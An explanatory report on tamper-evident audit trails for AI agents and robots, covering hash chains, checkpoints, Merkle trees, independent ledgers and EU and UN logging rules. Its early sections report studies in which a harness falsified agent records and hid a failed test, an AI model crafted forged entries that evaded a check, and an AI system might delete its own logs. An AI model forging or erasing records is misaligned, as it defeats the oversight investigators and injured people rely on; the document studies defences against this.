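*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would reveal a false record, using AI agents that write and repair computer programs. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the language model and its tools, and it also writes the record. The researchers made one harness, aider, falsify its record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the entries were already false when the harness added them to the chain.

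A program outside the harness kept a log, which the researchers call a ledger. It stored every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the record, counting anything only in the ledger as an omission and anything only in the record as a fabrication. This comparison revealed all 28 falsehoods.

That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less effective. When three readers voted on each of 115 records that contained a single alteration, they detected 37 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the originals.

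In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The ledger's copy of the messages therefore contained the same false result. But the ledger also had the test process's exit code, a number that shows whether the process succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. On a robot, a faulty driver might falsely report to both the planner and the log that the wheels had stopped. A second copy of that message would repeat the error, so investigators would need a separate measurement of the wheels.

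The tests covered only software agents, on tasks that took at most seven minutes. An operator who controlled the ledger could rewrite it, so Dai and colleagues compared the ledger from the harder test with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched.

### Independent records of a machine

A robot's surroundings and components offer several records that its planning software does not write.

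| Record | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in the motor controller | How many commands the controller carried out | Who sent them, or whether the wheels gripped |
| Network capture | Which messages passed one point, and when | Why the software sent them, or anything that took another route |
| Site camera | Where the robot and the people in view were | Commands, or anything out of view |
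| Safety controller, a separate device that can stop the machine | When it detected a hazard or cut the power | What the planner intended, or hazards its sensors do not cover |

*When an AI Agent Moves a Machine, What Can the Network Prove?* (Ripka, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent's command reaches a machine, the machine's server replies, and 179 milliseconds later another program reports movement. A network capture establishes the order of these messages, but not that the command caused the movement, because a safety device or a person may have intervened. Commands sent over a USB or serial cable do not appear in the capture, and encryption can hide the contents of other commands. Ripka writes for PacketSafari, which sells software for analysing captures, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can prove.

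Two records are not independent if one fault can damage both. If a safety controller and the planner draw power from the same battery, both may stop recording at the same moment. A site camera has its own power supply, but the company that operates the robot often owns the camera too. Investigators should ask who could have altered each record and whether it would have survived the accident.

### Making gaps visible

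Smitterberg and Chen's 51 recordings from a real robot show how hard it is to explain a gap afterwards. New data normally arrived every 20 milliseconds, but in two recordings they stopped for 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. The log format had no message counter, so the researchers cannot tell whether the network lost the data or whether the robot or the laptop stalled. The number of rows also overstated how much data the logs held, because the logger added a row up to 500 times a second whether or not anything new had arrived. About nine rows in ten repeated the one before. The current version stores counters for received, lost and corrupted packets.

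With sequence numbers, a missing message leaves a gap, such as a jump from 211 to 213. The sender has to assign the numbers, because if the recorder numbers messages as it saves them, a message lost in transit leaves no gap.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate recorders that number every entry on each channel and raise an alarm as soon as a number is missing. Before the system starts work, its operator would also publish a signed list of the channels it will record and those it knows it will not. Investigators could then tell whether missing evidence has disappeared or was never promised. The proposal is a design without test results, and it would not detect actions on a channel that has no recorder.

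Sequence numbers cannot reveal missing entries at the end of a log, because no later number follows them. After a crash that cuts the power, those may be the most important entries. Heartbeats, which are messages sent at regular intervals, can help if they carry the latest sequence number to another device. If the system sent one every second, investigators would know how many entries existed up to about a second before the power failed.

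Investigators can also compare the robot's records in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did. If the planner logged a command that the motor controller never carried out, it may have been lost or a safety layer may have blocked it. If the controller carried out a command that is not in the planner's log, someone may have used a handset, or the planner may have failed to log it. If the wheels turned without any command, someone may have pushed the robot.

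Each ledger entry should confirm only one entry in the record, so that one real stop by a robot cannot confirm two logged stops. When Dai and colleagues asked an AI model to add false entries that would escape their check, it succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record. They stopped this by adopting the one-to-one rule.

Some mismatches are harmless. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the comparison at first flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a tool's last output never goes back to the model. A robot's wheels also keep turning briefly after a stop command. Engineers should document such exceptions before an accident, because an operator could use exceptions written afterwards to explain away a real gap.

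### Recording refusals

Sometimes an action is missing from the audit trail because a component rejected it. Dai and colleagues found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected calls were missing from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

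Suppose a robot's planner orders hard braking and a safety layer blocks the command because the load might fall on someone. If the log contains neither the order nor the block, investigators will conclude that the planner never ordered braking. Each record of a blocked command should therefore include the command, its trace identifier, the component that blocked it, and the rule applied, with its version. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi et al., 2026) describes software that does something similar for AI agents, recording every exchange between an agent and its surroundings along with decisions about what the rules allow.

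A record of proposed actions cannot show why an action was never proposed. If the planner never considered braking, investigators need its inputs to find out why, and its heartbeat signals to show that it was running at the time.

### Measuring coverage

An operator could measure how well its robots' movements connect to requests:

command coverage = commands with an unbroken path to a request / all commands the motors carried out

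The total number of commands used to calculate coverage should come from the motor controller. Suppose the controller has carried out 10,000 commands, the log contains 9,700 of them, and 9,500 of those can be traced to a request. Coverage is then 95 percent, but calculating it from the log alone would give 97.9 percent because the log omits 300 commands.

A log can have a serious gap even when most readings arrive on time. In Smitterberg and Chen's recordings, 98.8 percent of the intervals between new readings were close to normal, but the robot could have walked a long way during the 49.4 seconds without data. Operators should therefore also report the longest gap and the coverage in the seconds around each emergency stop. They can test these figures by staging events, such as a power cut during a test run or 100 movements made with a handset, and then checking what the log contains.

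None of the published figures measures command coverage for robots in everyday use. Ito and colleagues reported 100 percent for expected links along one data path in a simulated car, and Temel reported 99 percent for continuity in a simulated warehouse. Smitterberg and Chen worked with a real robot, but they measured how regularly data arrived, not whether commands led back to a request.

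## How can the audit trail be protected against tampering?

Several parties could alter a log or delete entries from it between an accident and the time an investigator reads it. A defence that works against one of them may not work against another.

| Who | Opportunity | Example with a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Breaks into the robot or the server that stores its logs | Sends the robot into a closed aisle, then deletes the command |
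| Operator | Owns the robot and usually reaches it first after an accident | Changes a logged speed from 1.2 to 0.5 m/s |
| Manufacturer | Can update the software and may hold its keys | Removes the entries that show the mapping software stalling |
| AI system | Has write access to the disk that holds its own log | Deletes old logs to make room for a new map |

As the last example shows, an AI system could destroy evidence without intending to hide it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) keeps the log of an AI agent's actions on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials. A robot could have a separate recorder that accepts new entries from the planner but has no command for changing old ones.

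That would not stop the people who control the recorder. In *Black Block Recorder*, White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) warn that people can have unsupervised access to a robot, and that collusion with its manufacturer after an incident could lead to a shortened or altered log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns deployers the job of protecting logs. In a warehouse, the deployer is the operator, who may have the most to gain from altering the log, so outsiders need a way to check it for themselves.

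Most methods reveal changes rather than prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey note in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can stop somebody from deleting a log. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. White and colleagues considered write-once memory too expensive for mass-produced robots, given how much data they generate.

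### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. If one character of the data changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the formula as

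C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

where X_i is record i, C_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses an empty value.

Suppose someone, after an accident, changes the speed in the second of three records. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
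|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan, version 3: shortcut, aisle 4 | 8c1e | 8c1e |
| 2 | Command: 1.2 m/s, changed to 0.5 m/s | 3b70 | e95a |
| 3 | Bumper contact | d246 | 17fc |

An investigator who recalculates the chain from the start gets e95a for record 2, where the log has 3b70. If the forger had replaced 3b70 with e95a, the mismatch would appear at record 3 instead.

To hide the edit, the forger must also recalculate every later fingerprint. This is easy with a plain hash chain because the hash function is public and needs no secret. The software in *AuditWeave* (2026) adds about 44,600 entries a second to a hash chain on one processor core. At that speed, a forger could rebuild the chain for a full day of a robot's log, recorded at 100 entries a second, in just over three minutes.

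Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, since the remaining records still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software that filters what AI assistants see on a user's screen, acknowledges this weakness in the software's log. The software's chain check accepts a shortened log, and even an empty one.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint gives investigators a record to compare the chain with. At regular intervals, the robot sends a signed copy of its latest fingerprint and entry number to a witness who does not control the log. The witness could be an insurer, the building's owner or a workplace regulator, and learns nothing about the log's contents.

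Suppose the robot deposits the fingerprint of entry 5,000 at 09:14:00. If the operator later edits entry 4,300 and rebuilds the chain, the fingerprint of entry 5,000 will no longer match the deposited one. If the operator deletes everything after entry 4,200, the log will have no entry 5,000 to compare with the deposited fingerprint.

An operator could also keep two versions of the log, each with a valid chain, and send checkpoints from one to the insurer and from the other to the regulator. Crosby and Wallach propose that the recipients compare checkpoints, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Someone also has to check the checkpoints, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular one can tamper with the entries it covers.

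Using a witness requires very little equipment. In *Accountability of Things* (2023), smart devices send a fingerprint of each log entry to an outside "log notary". Each device calculates two fingerprints per entry and stores only one extra value.

Machines can also store evidence of each other's records. Schneier and Kelsey describe a protocol in which two machines each record the other's latest fingerprint in their own log, so a forger would have to alter both logs. This helps little in a warehouse where one company controls all the robots, but neighbouring vehicles on the road usually have different owners. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review, describes a scheme in which a car uploads its crash data to a cloud server and sends evidence of the upload to nearby vehicles.

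### Keys that change with every entry

A robot that spends hours out of contact cannot send checkpoints. Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for such machines. It protects the entries that a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. The machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. In slightly simplified form, it then does the following for each entry j:

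1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from A_j and adds the result to a hash chain, which gives the fingerprint Y_j.
2. It calculates an authentication code, Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), which nobody can produce without the key A_j.
3. It calculates the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and permanently deletes A_j.

An intruder who takes over after entry 5,000 finds the key for entry 5,001. Hash functions cannot be run backwards, so the intruder cannot calculate any earlier key and cannot read or rewrite the earlier entries. The intruder can still delete them, but the trusted computer can derive every key from A₀ and will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

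The encryption key also depends on the type of entry, so the trusted computer can give a maintenance firm access to the motor data but not the voice recordings.

The machine writes a closing entry when it finishes and then deletes its last key, so that a shortened log can be detected. An intruder who arrives later cannot cut the log short and add a valid closing entry. But a robot that loses power in a collision cannot write one either, so a missing closing entry after a crash could mean tampering or power loss.

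The method cannot protect anything written after the takeover, because the machine then logs whatever the intruder wants. A manufacturer that runs the trusted computer, or an operator that copied A₀ at the start, could also calculate all the keys and forge the entire log. Someone with no stake in the outcome should therefore hold A₀.

### Proving one record among a million

To check one record in a hash chain against a checkpoint, an investigator needs all the records between them, or at least their fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach use a tree instead. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left at the top:

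```
top hash   H = hash of C and G
pairs      C = hash of A and B      G = hash of D and F
records    A (record 1)  B (record 2)  D (record 3)  F (record 4)
```

The top hash is the checkpoint. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator gives the investigator the record and the hashes A and G. The investigator hashes record 2 to get B, combines it with A to get C, and combines C with G. If the result is H, the record is genuine.

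A proof for a log of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In a test with 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's software produced complete proofs of about 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain would have required an average of 40 million hashes.

The tree also allows a short proof that a log has only grown. The operator supplies enough hashes for an auditor to calculate both an old top hash and a new one without reading the older entries. If both match the deposited checkpoints, nobody has changed those entries.

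Adding a record to a tree takes more work as the log grows, but adding one to a chain always takes the same amount. White and colleagues chose a chain because a robot has much less computing power than the computers used to audit it. However, Crosby and Wallach's tree-based software processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, including signatures, which would be more than enough for a robot that writes 100 spans a second.

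### Camera and lidar data

The self-driving workload used earlier to estimate storage has nine data streams, most of them from cameras and lidars. The robot can divide each stream into one-second chunks and add only each chunk's fingerprint to the chain, instead of every message. The fingerprints take up 288 bytes a second, or about 25 MB a day, compared with 8.93 TB for the data itself.

The robot still has to hash all the data. *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020) reports an average of less than 500 nanoseconds per hash on a laptop processor. The hashed data were features extracted from sensor data, and a whole camera image would take much longer to hash.

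If one message in a chunk is missing or altered, the whole one-second chunk fails the check, and the investigator cannot tell which message caused the failure. A small tree within each chunk would solve this, but it would require storing a fingerprint for every message. If the robot has overwritten a chunk, the chunk's fingerprint shows only that the data once existed.

### The last minute before a crash

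Suppose a robot sends a checkpoint every 60 seconds, the last one at 09:14:00, and hits somebody at 09:14:50. The operator could delete every entry after 09:14:00 and claim that the recorder failed at that moment. The rest of the log would match every checkpoint, but the investigator would have no record of the plan, the speed command or the impact.

The robot should therefore send an extra checkpoint as soon as something goes wrong. A fingerprint and a signature take only about 100 bytes, so they fit in a single network packet. Hard braking is a better trigger than bumper contact alone, because the impact may break the antenna or battery cable.

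Alternatively, the robot could send a checkpoint every second, or about 9 MB a day. If the witness also logs when each one arrives, an operator who truncated the log at 09:14:00 would have to explain why checkpoints kept arriving for another 50 seconds.

A checkpoint can show missing entries but cannot restore them. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) points out that once a vehicle's event data recorder is damaged, nobody can recover or verify what it held. A robot needs storage that can survive an impact, as airliners have, and enough reserve power to finish writing its entries.

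The recording software also has to define when an entry counts as saved. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that records AI policy decisions and makes this definition explicit for each request. A robot could wait to start moving until an entry is in permanent storage, but it should not delay an emergency stop for logging.

Recording also has to resume after a power failure. In some earlier systems, each checkpoint commits the recorder to a secret key that it must reveal in the next one, so a recorder that loses the key cannot continue. White and colleagues avoid this by using the previous fingerprint as the key for the next:

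h_i = HMAC(h_{i−1}, record i)

HMAC is a standard way to calculate an authentication code with a hash function. After a power failure, the robot can continue from the last fingerprint it has. But anyone who has the log can also get the keys, so HMAC does not prove who wrote the entries. For that, White and colleagues rely on access rules in the ledger that receives the checkpoints.

### Agent Flight Recorder

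*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that use software tools, which combines a chain, trees and checkpoints. Each entry has fields for the action the agent proposed, the rules applied to it, any human approval, the action as carried out and its effects. The entry also records the information the agent used, the software versions and who delegated the task.

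The version field holds hashes of the program files. A similar field for policy files would help the safety officer imagined in the ROS 2 discussion, who wanted proof that nobody had changed the robot's policy after the accident. The officer could hash the policy found on the robot and compare the result with the hash in the log.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a tree from every 100 of them. It then combines the top hash of each tree, M_t, with the result for the previous one:

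R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

It records R_t as the checkpoint on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. If the operator deletes a whole batch of 100 entries, the next R_t no longer matches the remaining entries.

To test detection, the researchers made each type of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries.

| Change | Detected with the chain alone | With trees added | With blockchain checkpoints added |
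|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Entries in a different order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because in this design an entry's fingerprint appears only in the entry after it. The second version went undetected until there was a checkpoint to compare it with, because both versions were internally valid. These results come from a single run with changes the researchers had planned. The researchers also note that an intruder could still cut off the end of the log unless there is a copy elsewhere.

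Recording an entry with the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for an ordinary log. The paper describes all 48 microseconds as added delay, but its own figures show that the protection added about 27. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272.

The slowest 1 percent of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the software prepares and signs a checkpoint after every 100 entries. A motor controller that runs 500 times a second would miss about 15 cycles if it waited for one of these entries, so a robot's recorder should run separately from its control loops. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder on one Apple computer with mostly artificial workloads, using 38 events from real runs of a coding agent as a check, so the results do not show how it would perform on a robot.

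### Tests on robots

In *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2022), two robots drove round a 40-square-metre room with shelves and recorded the objects they recognised on a blockchain. The researchers also tested the system at more than 200 messages a second. *Event-driven Fabric Blockchain -- ROS 2 Interface* (2023) describes a faster connection, intended for controlling robots remotely. Round trips took less than half a second at over 100 messages a second, both in simulation and in real settings. Half a second would be a long delay for a braking command, but it is fast enough for a checkpoint.

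*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorder for ROS robots that stores only proofs of integrity on a public blockchain and keeps the recorded messages in ordinary files. The researchers tested it in three navigation scenarios and report that it did not impair the robot's performance.

### Keys in hardware and signatures at the sensor

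If the key that signs checkpoints is stored in an ordinary file, an intruder or the operator can copy it and sign a false log. A secure chip, or an isolated part of the main processor, can sign data without releasing the key. *EmLog* (2017) does this on small devices such as wearables and sensors, using the isolated area that ARM builds into its processors.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that holds its keys in secure hardware and signs a record of each action an AI agent takes on an outside service. The agent itself never signs records. Each request the agent sends to a service includes the latest fingerprint of the log, which gives the service evidence that can later be checked against the log. With a similar design, a warehouse robot would send fingerprints to the landlord's lift, the automatic doors and the charging station. Somebody with full control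 of the computer could still stop the program, but its regular signed signals, called heartbeats, would also stop and reveal the gap. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

Secure hardware signs whatever it receives, so it would also sign a camera image that faulty or malicious software had altered on its way to the chip. White and colleagues reduce this risk with an isolated recorder that gets its messages directly from each source. For stronger protection, a camera could sign its images with its own key before sending them. Each signature would need to cover a counter and the time, or somebody could replace an image of the accident with a genuine one from the day before.

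Even then, the signature shows only which device produced the data and that nobody has changed them since, not that the measurements are accurate. A camera with a blocked lens would sign a black image, and a wheel sensor would sign a speed of 1.2 m/s while the wheels were spinning on a wet floor. In the story of Rose's care robot, the sensors damaged by disinfectant would have produced bad data with valid signatures.

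### A blockchain or a simple witness?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a public blockchain because every other kind of checkpoint requires the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. An injured worker will have made no such agreement with the robot's operator and may not trust the operator's insurer. With a public blockchain, anyone who has the record and its proof can check them.

A blockchain run by a closed group offers less protection. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues warn that authorised members could change a block and recalculate the ones after it. If the operator, the manufacturer and the insurer were the only members, the worker would have to trust that they had not colluded to alter the record.

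The cost of using a public blockchain depends on which one the robot uses and how often. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the fees from assumed prices. They estimated that a checkpoint costs about $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $0.0023 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one checkpoint a minute, the daily fees per robot would be about $9,900 on Ethereum and $3.30 on the cheaper network. At one a second, the fees would be about $198 a day even on the cheaper network, while a simple witness would need to receive only 9 MB of data a day.

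White and colleagues note that a blockchain preserves the order of entries but doesn't guarantee their exact times. It also cannot restore a log that the operator has lost, because it holds only fingerprints of the logs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on an auditor, but they did not test these alternatives. For most warehouses, two witnesses with opposing interests, such as the insurer and a trade union, should be enough, because an operator could not hide a change without the help of both. The witnesses could also publish one fingerprint of their own records on a public blockchain each day, for a fraction of a cent on the cheaper network. That would protect the worker if both witnesses later proved unreliable.

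### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

Camera images and voice recordings can identify people, so an operator may have to erase them later. If they were part of the chain, erasing them would look like tampering. The robot can avoid this by encrypting the data, storing it separately and putting only a cryptographic fingerprint in the chain. When the operator destroys the key or the encrypted data, nobody can read the contents, but the chain still passes verification.

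Kodathala's system erases the encrypted contents of entries past their retention period, but it keeps the entries themselves and logs the erasure. If an operator used this function to delete images of an accident, an investigator could see which entries had lost their contents.

Destroying an entry's key makes the entry permanently unreadable only if the key cannot be recalculated. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, so that an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The software derives these keys from one key for the whole batch, so a deleted key can be derived again while the batch key exists. By their formula, the batch key can in turn be recalculated from a master secret. A robot that must be able to erase single recordings would be better off with an independent random key for each.

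Short or predictable contents can also be guessed from the fingerprint. If an entry contains only a worker's staff number, anyone could hash every possible number and see which one matches the fingerprint. To prevent this, the software can add a random value to the contents before hashing and destroy that value when it destroys the key.

Sometimes an investigator needs only part of a record. *NovaFabric* (2026) lets an operator remove secrets from an AI agent's records under a signed statement and share the rest.

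Crosby and Wallach address the opposite risk, that an operator deletes too much. The software marks important entries when it writes them, and each hash higher in the tree also covers whether any entry below it is marked. If a robot marked every emergency stop, its operator could later delete routine entries and still prove that it had kept every emergency stop entry.

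## What must be recorded by law, for how long, and who can obtain it?

Before deleting routine log entries, an operator has to know which ones the law requires it to keep, and that depends on the machine. Carmakers have been subject to recorder rules for years, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires logging for robots from January 2027. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires logging, but lawmakers have postponed that requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

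### Cars

Part 563, the US rule on event data recorders, governs what a recorder must store if a car has one, but does not require carmakers to fit one. UN Regulation 160, the international counterpart, covers passenger cars and light vans. As published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. It also does not require data from sensors that the car lacks or that were not working. Leaving out the date and time helps protect drivers' privacy, but prevents investigators from using clock time to match the recording to the driving software's log.

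Regulators added another device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), to show whether a person or the software was driving at the time of an incident. According to TRL, a British transport research company, it also helps determine whether the system followed the correct fallback procedure. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, requires a DSSAD. The device makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a severe failure. It records the date and time of each entry to the second. An investigator could learn that the system asked the driver to take over at 14:32:07, but not what its sensors had picked up around the car or what it planned to do.

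In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted much broader requirements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) whose safety-relevant data are available for oversight.

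Under the working group's April 2026 guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the device should log when a driving feature starts or stops, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safer state. The device should also store continuous motion and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision. The drafters later moved this guidance into an annex of the regulation. They also agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

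In the Tempe crash, that window would have covered everything from the software's first detection of the pedestrian. In San Francisco, it would have ended before the Cruise car's final stop, so unless the car's second movement triggered a new recording, the last images would show the car still dragging the pedestrian.

News reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after adoption, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because governments have six months to object to a new UN regulation. The parallel text is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

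China has a national standard for these devices, GB 44497-2024, in force since 1 January 2026. It combines time-stamped events with continuous data around collisions. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the government is drafting mandatory standards for the automated driving systems themselves, with more detailed requirements than the UN text.

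| Rule | What the device stores | Date and time | Link from a decision to its originating request |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Seconds of vehicle motion and driver inputs around a crash | No | No |
| UN Regulation 160 | Similar data | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, failures | Yes | No |
| UN Regulation 185 and its parallel text | Events as above, plus motion, sensor data and images around a trigger | Yes | None in the summary of the guidance |
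| China's GB 44497-2024 | Events, plus continuous data around a collision | Yes | None known |

For a privately owned car, the activation entry is close to a record of the request, since the driver usually pressed the button. But for a driverless taxi, the request may come from a passenger's app, a dispatch program or a remote assistant, and an entry that the system was active at 14:32 would be the same in all three cases.

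Regulators could still add a request field, and the working group has asked for a mandate to keep amending both texts. Suppliers would probably resist this field, as their European association, CLEPA, objects to the amount of data already required. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle designs. That complaint applies less to a 16-byte identifier than to 14 seconds of images from several cameras. Governments and industry still disagree about sampling rates for the next revision of Regulation 160.

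### Robots and other machinery

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their safety-relevant software, legitimate or not, and of any change to that software or its settings. They must also be able to show at any time which software they need to operate safely. This would give the safety officer in the ROS 2 discussion part of what she asked for, namely a record of the software version on the robot and of later changes to it.

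The regulation requires the log of interventions and new versions of safety software to reach back five years from each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and can work with varying degrees of autonomy, it must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep that data for one year.

That second duty is narrower than it first appears. A manufacturer could argue that a model whose training ended before the sale does not evolve. Also, the drive computer set the speed of 1.2 m/s in aisle 7. If a separate safety system handles emergency stops, the required record might explain why that system did not intervene earlier, but not why the planner sent the robot south.

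Both clauses also limit the data's use to demonstrating conformity with the regulation, after a reasoned request from a national authority. Neither clause gives the injured worker or her insurer a right of access, so they need another law to obtain the log.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act attaches its logging duties to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or helps to make safe, a product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk because somebody uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or the safety of an electricity grid. Five articles matter to an investigator:

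- Article 12: the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19: the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its name, keeps those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- Article 21: the provider gives a competent authority access to the logs on a reasoned request.
- Article 26: the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, monitors it, reports serious incidents and keeps the logs for at least six months.
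- Article 73: the provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days or within 10 if somebody has died, and investigates them.

Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of an incident. An engineer who installs a corrected model on a robot the morning after an accident could break this rule.

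The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the first four of these articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

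Mahale points out that Article 73 was not postponed, so in his reading providers have had to investigate serious incidents since 2 August 2026 without any duty to have kept a log. The text does leave that gap, but the amendment that postponed the logging duty also postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, a provider could argue that Article 73 does not cover any systems, and a court might agree.

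### Robots leave the AI Act

For most robots, the larger change is that the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's logging articles do not apply to AI in Section B products, which already included road vehicles and aircraft. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

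The European Commission must fill the gap by adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, but the list leaves out Articles 21 and 26. Omitting Article 21 may not reduce the authority's access much, since the Machinery Regulation has its own provision for reasoned requests. Omitting Article 26 looks more serious because it requires the user of a system to keep the logs it controls, and in a warehouse the user is the site operator. Unless the Commission goes beyond its list, a robot maker will have to keep logs but the company that runs the robot will not.

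Whether a robot's AI counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The European Union has clarified that AI used solely for efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people is. A route planner could fit either description. Article 6 also covers only products that an outside body must assess before sale, so a robot that relies on a conventional laser scanner for its safety functions may not count as high-risk, even if a neural network plans every movement.

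The records of a single request can also fall under two laws. Software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour is listed in Annex III of the AI Act. If the same program also dispatches robots, its records would come under the AI Act from December 2027, while the robots' records would come under the Machinery Regulation.

### Does the AI Act say what a log must contain?

Mahale claims that the Act prescribes no minimum log content for any Annex III use except biometric identification. He is right that the Act contains only one list of required content, and that list does not cover Annex I products. Article 12(3) requires systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features to log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

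Article 12(2) requires logging to enable the recording of events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Mahale treats these purposes as an upper limit on what a provider must log, but they also set a lower limit, so "no minimum content whatsoever" goes too far. A log that left out every emergency stop would do little to help identify risks, and a log with no software versions would make a substantial modification hard to detect.

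His narrower point still holds. A provider can serve all three purposes with a log that contains the robot's emergency stops, speeds and faults but no map versions or parent links. Nobody could determine from that log which component sent the robot into the worker, yet the provider would have a good argument that it had complied. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about auditors, since Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

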